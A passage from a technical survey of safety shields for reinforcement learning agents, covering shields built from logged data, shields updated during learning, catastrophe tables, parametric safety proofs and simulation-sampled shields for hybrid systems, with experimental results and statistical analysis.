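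The experiments tested SPIBB and a second algorithm, DUIPI, which lowers the estimated value of an action when the estimate is uncertain. Each test collected a log, computed one policy with the shield and one without, and evaluated both in the true MDP. The paper reports the average return over 1,000 repetitions and over the ten worst of them.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | θ | What the agent must avoid |
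|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 4 | 0.2 | five trap states |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 5 | 0.2 | drifting over a waterfall |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | 0.2 | holes in slippery ice |
| Pac-Man | about 118,000 | 4 | 0.01 | two ghosts that move at random |

With small logs, the shielded algorithms had higher returns than the unshielded ones, and the difference was usually larger in the worst repetitions. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded repetitions did better than the average unshielded one at every log size. With large logs, both versions reached similar returns.

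The evidence on safety is indirect, because the study reports returns instead of the frequency of violations. In these benchmarks only unsafe states have a negative reward, so a negative return means a policy sometimes enters them. The shielded policies had positive average returns in all benchmarks except the random MDPs, where they started slightly below zero. But a positive return doesn't show that the risk is below θ, since rewards at the goal can outweigh the penalties for occasionally entering unsafe states.

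On Frozen Lake, the shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal, although the specification requires reaching it. A memoryless shield only checks that the goal is still reachable after each action, so the agent can delay reaching it forever.

### When the data are too few

The main objections to worst-case shields are that they block too many actions and that designers cannot build them from little data, as happened in the slippery version of Pac-Man.

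Suppose a run has 100 steps, and every action could in principle cause a fall but none did in N attempts at each. With an error rate of 0.00005 for each interval, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of a fall is about 10.6/N per step, so the worst-case risk over the run is roughly 1,060/N. Bringing that risk below 0.05 takes about 21,000 attempts at each action the robot needs, even if the robot can't actually fall.

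The adversary is also harsher than the data justify, because it can set every probability to the most dangerous end of its interval at once. The random errors in hundreds of independent estimates are extremely unlikely to all point in the dangerous direction.

The budget shield itself adds little to this caution. In theory, it allows every policy that is safe for all MDPs in the intervals, apart from small losses caused by an inexact β or the abstraction. The rest of the caution comes from the intervals, and better intervals or more samples reduce it. Earlier robust shields added restrictions of their own by fixing a set of allowed actions for each state.

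Learning before the first run that no shield exists is also useful, because it shows that the data don't support the required safety level. With a shield built from point estimates, the system would have run anyway. Knowing this, the designer can sample the actions that contribute most to the worst-case risk, or openly accept a higher risk limit.

Galesloot and colleagues instead relax the rule. Where no action passes the threshold, their shield allows the action that comes closest and any others within a small margin of it. This makes the shield usable with any amount of data, but their theorem assumes that every state has an action that passes. That assumption is very hard to meet in Pac-Man. With a threshold of 0.01 and the error budget spread over all transitions, ruling out a possible collision takes about 80,000 records of the same action in the same state, even if none of them ended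 in a collision. The shield probably relied on the relaxed rule in most states there. If so, the good results show that ranking actions by worst-case risk works well in practice, but they are not evidence for the guarantee.

A loose threshold chosen to compensate for wide intervals causes trouble once more data narrows them. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that worked well for small logs and kept them for large ones. As the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed more actions, and in some benchmarks the shielded baseline got worse. A threshold of 0.2 may be tolerable while wide intervals overstate the risk, but with enough data it permits a real risk of nearly 0.2 per decision. It is safer to set the threshold to the risk the application can accept, even if no shield can meet it yet.

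By sorting the next states in the opposite order, a designer can also use the favourable ends of the intervals, as in the optimistic shield of Brorholt and colleagues. On the ledge, this lowers the calculated risk of driving on from the middle to 0.001, down from 0.054. The shield therefore allows driving on, but without a guarantee.

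## Updating the model and the shield while the agent is still learning

Without a log or a simulator that can start in any state, the data on what each action does have to come from the agent's own episodes. This is circular, because building a safe shield requires those data, and collecting them safely requires a shield.

Brorholt and colleagues set three goals for this situation. The final policy should be safe enough, it should earn a high reward, and the agent should commit few safety violations during training. The third goal conflicts with the other two because the agent has to take some risks to find out which actions are safe.

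### The loop

Their method assumes that the designer knows the transition graph but not the probabilities, and that the environment doesn't change. The agent uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state. Training works as follows:

1. Start with an empty record of transitions and an empty table.
2. Before the first episode, and again after every u episodes, estimate the transition probabilities from the record and compute a new shield.
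3. At each step, take the best allowed action with probability 0.95. Otherwise pick one at random from all actions, including the blocked ones.
4. Add the observed transition to the record and update the table.

By default, u is 1,000, the horizon is 100 steps and the risk threshold is 0.05. The estimator produces linearly updating intervals, and the pessimistic shield uses the worst-case probabilities within them. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows every action whose safety value is within 0.01 of the best.

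This fallback rule matters most at the start. Suppose every uncertain transition begins with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999. One action can slip into danger immediately, and another only after two slips in a row. Their worst-case safety values are about 0.0001 and 0.0002. Neither action passes, but the values are so close that the shield allows both. Extremely pessimistic intervals can therefore make the shield block almost nothing. Without data, the shield can only favour actions that the graph alone shows to be safe, such as taking a road that cannot lead to danger.

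In the experiments, the pessimistic shields mostly relied on the fallback until the first update, so the agent had little protection during its first 1,000 episodes. The first update changed the shield so much that the reward dropped in three of the five environments. The reward recovered as the agent adapted to the new set of allowed actions.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* uses a similar loop, but that method also has to learn the states.

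### Pessimism, optimism and exploration

An optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, treats almost every action as safe at first and blocks an action only once enough failures are on record. A pessimistic shield does the reverse and waits for evidence of safety. (Heck and colleagues use the same two words differently. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the parts of the run that chance ruled out, and their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite.)

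Suilen and colleagues explore optimistically to collect data, then compute a pessimistic policy from it. Brorholt and colleagues suggest a similar approach for shields as future work, starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the required safety.

One current solution is to let random exploration ignore the shield, because a pessimistic shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data to judge. In experiments that restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two the agent missed better ones.

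The drawback is that the shield no longer limits the risk during training. For example, an agent beside a pit might have four actions, one of them fatal. Even under a perfect shield, it takes the fatal action with probability 0.05/4, or 0.0125, at each step. Over ten such steps, it has about a 12% chance of falling in.

Exploring through random actions is also inefficient. If a safe route begins with three particular blocked actions in a row, and each state offers three actions, the agent takes that route about once in 216,000 attempts. Brorholt and colleagues propose directing exploration toward rarely tried states and actions instead.

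### Results in five environments

The study compared 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. One baseline had no shield, only a penalty in the reward for violations. Another had a shield computed from the exact MDP. The aircraft environment came from earlier work, and the other four were new:

- In "aircraft", the agent must keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random.
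- In "antlion", an ant has to get around a predator and is more likely to slip toward it the closer it gets.
- In "sinkholes", the agent can choose among several goals and must avoid holes.
- In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one.
- In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

The table shows the average reward of the final policies and the percentage of their episodes that were unsafe.

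| Environment | States | Reward, no shield | Unsafe, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Unsafe, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.36 | 7.3% | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | 6.62 | 9.0% | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 65.62 | 3.7% | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 30.35 | 99.2% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield made the largest difference where risky behavior earned high rewards. In gravity, unshielded agents almost always crashed in the end because the checkpoint rewards outweighed the penalty. The shield with the exact model had an unsafe rate of 4.5% and a reward of 19.86. Because the adaptive agent didn't know the probabilities, it earned less than half that reward, but it was no less safe. In sinkholes, the shield lowered the reward and barely affected the final policy's safety.

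In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training with the adaptive shield as with the exact-model shield, even though the adaptive shield started out weak. The learned model's average error fell mainly at the first update and changed little afterward. The estimates kept improving for the transitions the agent used, but these are a small part of the model. Making the whole model accurate would require many visits to dangerous states, so a large average error isn't necessarily a problem.

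### Why pessimism did not help the aircraft

In the aircraft environment, the final policies were unsafe slightly more often with the pessimistic shield than without a shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and uses it often, so the intervals along it become narrow. Rarely visited states keep wide intervals and look worse, even if they are safer. The shield then keeps the agent on the imperfect route.

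For example, say route A has a true violation risk of 8%, and the agent has taken it 1,000 times, with 80 violations. Route B has a true risk of 2%, and the agent has taken it 20 times without a violation. The last two columns use linearly updating intervals that initially span 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths of 5 and 10.

| Route | True risk | Observed frequency | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate |
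|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| B | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 | below 0.0001 |

Under the pessimistic estimates, neither route meets the threshold of 0.05. The fallback allows A and blocks B, because B is more than 0.01 worse than A. Under the optimistic estimates, only B meets the threshold. The pessimistic shield would allow B after about 115 attempts with the expected two violations, but the agent can make those attempts only through random exploration.

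In the other environments, most actions passed the threshold after one or two updates. But the aircraft's shield kept relying on the fallback, because learning how a randomly moving opponent behaves takes much more data than learning about a fixed obstacle. One of the shields that didn't use worst-case probabilities had an unsafe rate of only 5.2% in the aircraft environment.

Pessimism guarantees safety only when some action passes the worst-case test. If none does, the fallback ranks actions by a mix of real danger and missing data. A designer can detect this problem by recording how often the shield uses the fallback, as the study did. A high rate after several updates means the threshold isn't controlling the agent's risk.

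### Estimators and update intervals

The study compared linearly updating intervals with PAC intervals and smoothed point estimates. Pessimistic PAC intervals gave an unsafe rate of 2.8% in antlion and 0.0% in gravity, both lower than the default estimator's. But the average reward in gravity was −2.56, so the agent was safe mainly because it achieved little. The PAC intervals need more data and sometimes never became narrow enough for actions to pass the threshold.

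In antlion, agents with point estimates almost never left the area around the start, possibly because smoothing with no data gives every next state the same probability. The resulting safety values differ clearly between actions, so the fallback steers the agent away from the predator from the first episode. With very wide intervals, all the values are close to zero and the fallback leaves the agent free to explore.

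More frequent updates did not reliably improve safety. The table shows the reward, followed by the unsafe rate, for three update intervals.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

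An early update probably commits the agent to whatever route it has found so far. This made the final policy more dangerous in the aircraft environment, but in the gravity environment it kept the agent away from the well. Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that was best in every environment, so a designer has to test several, preferably in a simulation.

Repeated updates also weaken the statistical guarantee. A run of 10,000 episodes with the default setting computes ten shields, nine of them from data. Each set of PAC intervals in the study has an error rate of 10% for the whole model, so summing over the nine updates, the probability that at least one set is wrong is at most 90%. It is probably much lower, since successive updates share most of their data, but the 90% confidence for a single update is not guaranteed for the whole run.

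The shield lets the agent repeat actions that succeed early and may block those that fail early, so the sample sizes depend on the results and can't be fixed in advance. A strict guarantee therefore needs confidence intervals that hold for every possible sample size at once. With an error rate of 0.00005 per interval, covering all sample sizes up to a million takes only about 2.3 times as much data to reach the same interval width.

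### When the horizon is too short

The crossroads results depended on the horizon. The final policy had no unsafe episodes with horizons of 100 steps or more, but with horizons from 6 to 75 steps, 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same percentage as without a shield.

Each road takes 100 steps, and the agent chooses between them only at the start. The safe road always passes the threshold, so the shield could allow the risky one only if its calculated risk within the horizon was at most 5%. Most of the danger must therefore have been more than 75 steps ahead. By the time it came within the horizon, the agent was already on the road and had no safer action left. More data could not have prevented this, because a shield with the exact probabilities and the same horizon would have allowed the same choice.

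In gravity, the effect was gradual:

| Horizon | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so a longer horizon made no difference. The horizon must cover the steps between the agent's last chance to avoid a danger and the danger itself. A designer can often estimate that distance from the transition graph before training.

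### Blocking an action after its first catastrophe

A much simpler way to learn a shield is to record the agent's mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) keep a table of every state-action pair that led to a catastrophe, and the shield blocks those pairs from then on. This method needs no transition graph or probabilities.

This shield offers no protection during the first episodes, because the table is empty. It guarantees only that the agent never makes the same mistake twice. If an environment contains 1,000 catastrophic pairs, the agent may cause 1,000 catastrophes. However, several agents can share a table, so that each mistake happens only once across all of them.

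The guarantee holds only if the states are discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent is told after a catastrophe which action caused it. The states must be discrete because an agent in a continuous environment almost never returns to exactly the same state.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a car drives onto an icy slope where every action ends in a crash ten steps later. Blocking the final action would not prevent the crash, because the mistake was driving onto the slope. The safety game finds such mistakes by working backward through the transition graph, but a table of incidents does not contain that graph. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backward or having experts investigate each accident, as aviation authorities do.

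One test added the table to PPO, a common learning algorithm. The agent crossed a grid in which a few tiles might contain lava, and the arrangement changed between episodes. The agent lost 1,000 points for stepping into lava and earned 10 for reaching the goal. The agent with the table learned the best policy and never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm in the comparison repeated at least one within 200 episodes. One of them made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it almost never moved. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables.

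In a random environment, the table would be too strict. If an action causes a crash once in a million attempts, the shield treats it as perfectly safe until the first crash, then blocks it forever.

### Following changing traffic

Forgetting old data is useful when the environment changes. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) attach shields to traffic lights. The controller proposes which direction gets the green light, and the shield may override it. The shield is designed to keep a long-run average penalty low, and this penalty increases with the imbalance between the queues and with each override. A bad shield therefore causes longer queues, and the method doesn't limit the probability of an accident.

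The model's state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's current command. Since queues have no fixed maximum, the shield uses a finite version of the model that treats all queue lengths above a cut-off as the same. The program estimates the transition probabilities from weighted counts. Each time it records the result of an action in a state, it multiplies all the counts for that state and action by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the observed next state.

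In an example with 162 possible next states, every count starts at 1 and λ is 0.9. After one observation, the count of the observed state is 1.9 and the others are 0.9. The observed state's estimated probability is 1.9/146.8, or about 0.013, compared with about 0.006 for each of the others.

Forgetting can be dangerous if the model has to track rare events. The main traffic experiment used λ = 0.3, so the counts for a pair eventually add up to only about 1.4 observations. If the next state were a crash, its estimated probability would jump to 0.7, then fall below 0.002 after five visits without another crash. Both estimates are badly wrong if the true probability is 0.01. A λ of 0.99 would give the model a memory of about 100 visits, which is still short for an event that rare.

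In traffic simulations, Pranger and colleagues saw only minor differences between values of λ. In one simulation, 65% of the cars began to arrive from a single direction after 500 seconds, and the fixed controller could not handle the change. After the first 1,000 seconds, the program computed a new shield every 500 seconds. The shields reduced the waiting time by orders of magnitude. In a second test, they blocked a highway in a simulation of Helsinki and placed shields at six junctions, with similar results.

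The cut-offs mattered more. They started at three cars per road, so the shield treated a queue of 20 the same as a queue of three. Where the penalty for overriding was high, it outweighed the benefit the shield calculated, so the shield rarely intervened. At each update, the program raised a cut-off if it had recorded a longer queue. After several updates, all the shields intervened equally often and performed equally well.

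Before the first update, the shield depends on the designer's initial estimate of normal traffic. It also depends on the controller, because the model includes the probabilities of its next commands. Including these probabilities makes the calculation fast. With a cut-off of nine cars, it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an older method that treated the controller as an opponent. But if the controller is still learning, its behaviour changes and the estimated probabilities become outdated. Pranger and colleagues left tests with controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning to future work.

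### Proving safety before the data arrive

An agent can be safe from its first step if the designer knows the form of the physical laws and has correct bounds, even very loose ones, on the unknown quantities in them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert proves once that a controller is safe for every value of these quantities within the bounds. The program then tightens the bounds during operation, and the same proof still applies.

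One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the real acceleration is g·u + r, where g and r are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train slows down by at least

b = (lower bound on g) · B − (upper bound on r)

A train moving at speed v needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop. The shield allows an acceleration only if the train could still stop in time by braking after the current control cycle.

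Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the train travels at 30 metres per second. With the initial bounds g ≥ 0.7 and r ≤ 0.2, b is 0.5 and the shield reserves 900 metres for braking. If measurements later show that g ≥ 0.9 and r ≤ 0.1, b rises to 0.8 and 563 metres are enough. The proof requires that tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive, so an update never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. The loop of Brorholt and colleagues lacks this property, so an update can block the agent's usual route.

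Each update that relies on noisy measurements has a small chance of producing a wrong bound. The designer sets a limit on the total chance of a wrong bound, called the safety budget, and each such update uses up part of it. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound based on a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56 to have an error rate of 10⁻⁸. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to 0.056. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps working with its last bounds.

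Choosing favourable measurements would invalidate this calculation. The program that selects which measurements to average may therefore use their locations and times, but not their values. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because earlier results may have influenced where the agent went next.

Feng and colleagues proved that with a safety budget of ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, including during the first episode. This requires that:

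- the equations cover everything the real system can do;
- the initial bounds are true;
- the measurement errors are independent and have the stated distribution;
- the system starts in a state from which it can still stay safe.

Four case studies compared an unshielded agent, a shield with adaptive bounds and a shield with fixed initial bounds. Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The table shows averages over three random seeds. The train on varying tracks was tested under two conditions.

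| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive bounds | Return, fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

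The adaptive bounds recovered most of the reward lost to caution. In the bridge task, the robot had to switch on a lamp and walk along a river until it saw the bridge. It never crossed with fixed bounds because it could not use what it had seen. Adaptive bounds let it learn to search for information before acting, which is far more directed exploration than picking random actions.

When the environment changes from episode to episode, the risk budget resets each time and the risks add up. The experiments used a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the total risk over 10,000 episodes is at most 0.001. The simulated systems obeyed the equations in the proofs, so the absence of crashes supports the method and its implementation, but it is not evidence that a real train obeys those equations.

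The proofs take some expert work. Software proved, with little or no help, 27 of the 32 statements that the case studies required. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

Finding true initial bounds may be harder. Suppose the designer assumes that g is at least 0.7, but ice has lowered it to 0.4. With r at 0.2, the train slows at only 0.2 metres per second squared and needs 2,250 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but the shield has reserved only 900. Looser initial bounds would cover the ice, but with g ≥ 0.2 and r ≤ 0.2 the guaranteed braking rate is zero, so the proof cannot show that a moving train will ever stop. The designer then has to measure the brakes where a failure does no harm, such as on a test track or in a simulator.

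## Building a shield by sampling a simulator of a hybrid system

Feng and colleagues could prove a train controller safe because they knew the form of the train's equations. Engineers often have only a simulator, a program that computes where a machine goes from one particular state. A simulator can also handle abrupt changes, which make proofs much harder. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete jumps is called a hybrid system. A bouncing ball is one example, since it moves smoothly through the air but its velocity reverses instantly when it hits the ground. Power converters, whose electronic switches open and close, are another.

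Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, built shields for hybrid systems from simulations alone. They divide the states into cells, run a few simulations from each cell and use the results as the transition graph of a safety game. They call this systematic simulation the "barbaric method", a term they credit to Oded Maler.

### Why exact reachability is out of reach

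Solving a safety game requires knowing which states can follow each action. For hybrid systems, this is a reachability problem. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that no algorithm can solve it in every case. This holds even when the only continuous variables are ordinary clocks and one stopwatch (a clock that can pause).

The proof turns a computer program into a hybrid system. Any program can run on a machine with just two counters, if the machine can add one to a counter, subtract one from it and check whether it is zero. Mitra explains in *Reachability analysis* how a clock can store a counter. With suitable constants, the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the clock values 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. To add one to the counter, the system halves the clock value by letting clocks run at different speeds. One discrete mode represents the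 end of the program. An algorithm that could always determine whether the system reaches this mode could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible.

The problem can be easier for individual systems. For the bouncing ball, an algorithm can decide whether one cell leads to another within one control period, but Brorholt and colleagues note that this may take doubly exponential time. If the equations contain trigonometric functions, even this one-period question becomes undecidable. Practical tools therefore approximate the answer, and for a shield it matters whether they find too many transitions or too few.

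### From a bouncing ball to a safety game

In the 2023 version of the example, the ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 metres above the ground. Each bounce preserves a random 85% to 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent chooses whether to hit the ball downward, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball is dead if it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less. The agent has to keep it alive for 120 seconds with as few hits as possible. Without a shield, an agent trained with a large penalty for a dead ball used about 48 hits per run and still wasn't safe.

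The state consists of the height p and the velocity v. The shield is built as follows:

1. Divide the plane of heights and velocities into rectangular cells of equal size.
2. Place n evenly spaced starting points along each dimension of every cell. In k dimensions, that makes n^k points per cell, or 16 for the ball with n = 4.
3. For each action, simulate one control period from every point and record the cell in which the simulation ends.
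4. Solve the safety game on the recorded transitions, starting from the cells that contain unsafe states.

During operation, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state. With cells of side 0.01, the ball's state space has 3.6 million cells. Simulating two actions from 16 points in each cell requires about 115 million short simulations, and the whole computation took 19 minutes.

The game checks safety only when the agent makes a decision. If a drone could fly through a thin wall between two decisions, the simulator has to record the collision permanently, or the game will not include that collision.

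### Choosing the grid

In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turned the method into an automatic tool within UPPAAL, a program for modelling and checking timed systems. The user writes the safety property and lists the variables, with a range and number of cells for each.

If the grid cells are too large, the calculation can mark safe states as unsafe. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* with a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and so never hits it. On a grid of four by four cells, every cell contains some state that leads to a cell already marked unsafe, so the calculation ends with no safe cells.

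Small cells require many simulations, especially in systems with many dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension and three starting points along each dimension of a cell, a two-dimensional system requires 90,000 simulations per action, and a four-dimensional one requires 8.1 billion.

The user can keep the grid small by leaving out variables. COSHY then sets each omitted variable to its initial value in every simulation. This is harmless for a variable that only measures performance, such as the number of hits in the ball example, or one that always has the same value when the agent acts, such as the clock that measures the time until the next decision. But UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* warns that leaving out state variables may produce an invalid strategy. For example, suppose a robot's model has a variable for whether the floor is wet, and the floor is initially dry. If the user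 omits that variable, every simulation takes place on a dry floor, and the shield will allow the robot to brake late even when the floor is wet.

The grid also needs limits, and the system may leave them. For the ball, the example uses heights from 0 to 11 metres and velocities from −13 to 13 metres per second, which a fast-falling ball can exceed. COSHY sends every such simulation to one extra cell that the game never leaves, and the user has four options:

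- stop with an error, which is the default;
- count the extra cell as safe;
- count it as unsafe;
- let the tool test some states outside the limits, and count the cell as unsafe if any of them is.

Counting states outside the grid as safe suits the ball, because a ball moving too fast for the grid is in no danger of stopping. Counting them as unsafe gives a stricter shield that forbids hitting a fast ball. Automatic testing leads to the same stricter shield, because the tool also tests impossible states, such as a stopped ball at a height of 22 metres. For a drone that might leave its mapped area, counting the outside as safe would mean assuming there are no obstacles there.

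### Choosing the number of simulations

To test the recorded transitions, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the state after a random action lay in one of the recorded next cells. With only three starting points per dimension and cells of side 1 or less, it did more than 99% of the time. Adding starting points improved this rate more than shrinking the cells did.

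A 120-second run has 1,200 decisions, so a miss rate of 1% would still mean about a dozen unrecorded transitions. Most would probably be harmless, because neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions. The measurement does not show how many lead from a cell marked safe to an unsafe one, which is what matters for the shield.

In the 2023 method, the designer can handle a random quantity by running simulations for evenly spaced values of it, as for the dimensions of a cell, or by always using its worst value, if the designer knows which value that is. For the ball, the worst value is the bounce that loses the most speed. Automatically detecting randomness in a model proved difficult during COSHY's development, so the tool lets the simulator draw random outcomes and repeats each simulation m times.

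Repeated simulation easily misses rare outcomes. In a two-dimensional cell with n = 3 and m = 20, the tool simulates each action 180 times. If a dangerous outcome has a 1% chance of occurring from every starting point, all 180 simulations miss it with probability 0.99^180, or about 16%. If 10,000 cells have such an outcome, the transition graph will omit it for about 1,600 of them.

### Why the errors are on the dangerous side

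In the safety game, the environment picks the worst next cell for the agent. If the simulations miss a possible next cell, the environment can't pick it, so an unsafe cell can look safe. Actions that lead to that cell from other cells can then look safe too, so one missing transition can affect cells many steps away. A missing transition can never make a safe cell look unsafe.

The grid has the opposite effect. If even one corner of a cell leads to another cell, the grid treats that transition as possible from the whole cell, which makes the game harder than reality. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that this extra caution often compensates for small sampling errors, but they state that a shield built from sampled transitions is not necessarily safe.

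The simulations can miss a danger that lies between their starting points. For example, a hopping robot jumps exactly 1 metre forward, and the cells are 1 metre long. If it starts between 0.22 and 0.28 metres into a certain cell, it falls into a 6-centimetre gap, but it lands safely from anywhere else in the cell. With n = 3, the simulations start at 0, 0.5 and just under 1 metre, and none ends in a fall. The graph therefore contains no fall, and the shield allows the jump from anywhere in the cell. If the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell, it falls in 6% of its jumps from there.

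| Points n | Starting points nearest the gap's range (metres) | Do the simulations find the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 0.5 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.2 and 0.4 | No |
| 9 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.2 and 0.3 | No |
| 18 or more | less than 0.06 apart | Always |

A larger n doesn't always give a better graph, because changing n moves the sample points. Increasing n from 3 to 5, 9 and then 17 is better, since each grid contains all the points of the previous one. In a system without randomness, each of these steps can only add transitions. But a sample point is certain to land in the gap only if the spacing is smaller than the gap's width, which a designer who doesn't know about the gap won't know.

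Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, analyse this problem for smooth systems whose starting states are drawn at random. They point out that a bound on the probability of the missed states does not bound how far those states lie from the sampled ones, and a rarely reached state can still be unsafe. To find the whole reachable set to within a distance r, it is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, to draw about

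(2 · e^(μT) · R / r)^k / (ρκ)

samples. Here k is the number of dimensions, R is the size of the starting region, T is the duration and μ measures how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart. The numbers ρ and κ become small if the sampling neglects some areas or the region has sharp corners. The short control period of a shield keeps e^(μT) close to 1, but the exponent k remains. For R/r = 10, the factor 20^k is 400 in two dimensions and 64 million in six. Liu and colleagues also proved that any method using only independent end points needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

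### Testing the finished shield

Because the transition graph may be incomplete, the designer has to test the shield. Statistical model checking does this by running the shielded agent many times in the simulator and counting the runs with a safety violation.

Suppose each run has a violation with probability p. Then N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is exactly 5%:

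p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N, this one-sided bound is about 3/N. UPPAAL's results for tests with no failures match a two-sided 99% interval, whose upper end is about 5.3/N.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound | Upper end of a two-sided 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.053% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.00053% |

A test like this would quickly reveal the hopping robot's unsafe jumps. If the robot jumps from random positions in the cell, the chance of 100 safe jumps in a row is only 0.2%. But if the range of positions that lead into the gap were 0.06 millimetres wide, there would be a 94% chance that 1,000 jumps all missed it.

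The designer has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for sequential testing. UPPAAL offers both, according to its *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*. Testing one shield after another until one passes also weakens the result. A shield with a true risk of 0.3% per run has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 runs. If a designer tests ten different shields with that risk, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Dividing the permitted error among the planned tests corrects for this, as it does for confidence intervals on transition probabilities.

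The bound applies only to the tested policy in the simulator, for runs with the same length and starting states as in the test. If the risk is 0.3% in every two-minute period, it is 8.6% over an hour. An error in the simulator affects both the shield and the test, so the test cannot reveal it.

A different policy can also be less safe under the same shield, because it may visit cells that the tested policy avoids. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with an agent that picks actions at random, because a trained agent might avoid danger without the shield's help. In the ball example, however, the random agent hits the ball more often than necessary, which keeps the ball fast. An agent trained to save hits can be a harder test. It has a reason to let the ball slow down until the shield forces a hit, so it probably depends on the shield's exact boundary much more often. It makes sense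 to test both agents and to repeat the tests after any further training.

The same kind of test works for policies without a shield. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) applied it to published neural-network policies for simulated walking robots. A policy passed if, with 99% confidence, its probability of reaching an unsafe state such as a fall was at most 1%. Of the 25 policies, 19 failed. Their training method adds the failed scenarios to the training set and continues until the policy passes, which requires well over 1,000 runs in a row without a failure.

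### Published results

The 2023 study tested each shield with a random agent for a million runs. Apart from the ball, the study covered a car that follows another car, a converter that raises 10 volts to 15, and an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank within limits.

| System | Cells | n | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 900,000 | 2 | under 2 minutes | violation found |
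| Ball | 900,000 | 4 to 16 | 2 to 11 minutes | no violations |
| Ball | 3.6 million | 2 to 16 | 17 to 57 minutes | no violations |
| Car | 190,000 | 2 | under 2 minutes | start state marked unsafe |
| Car | 1.5 million | 2 to 4 | 13 to 36 minutes | no violations |
| Converter | 310,000 | 2 | 41 seconds | no violations |
| Converter | 310,000 | 3 and 4 | 2 to 4 minutes | start state marked unsafe |
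| Converter | 1.7 million | 2 to 4 | 4 to 18 minutes | no violations |
| Converter | 7 million | 2 to 4 | 16 to 79 minutes | no violations |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 2 | 3 minutes | start state marked unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 2 to 4 | 32 minutes to 5.4 hours | no violations |

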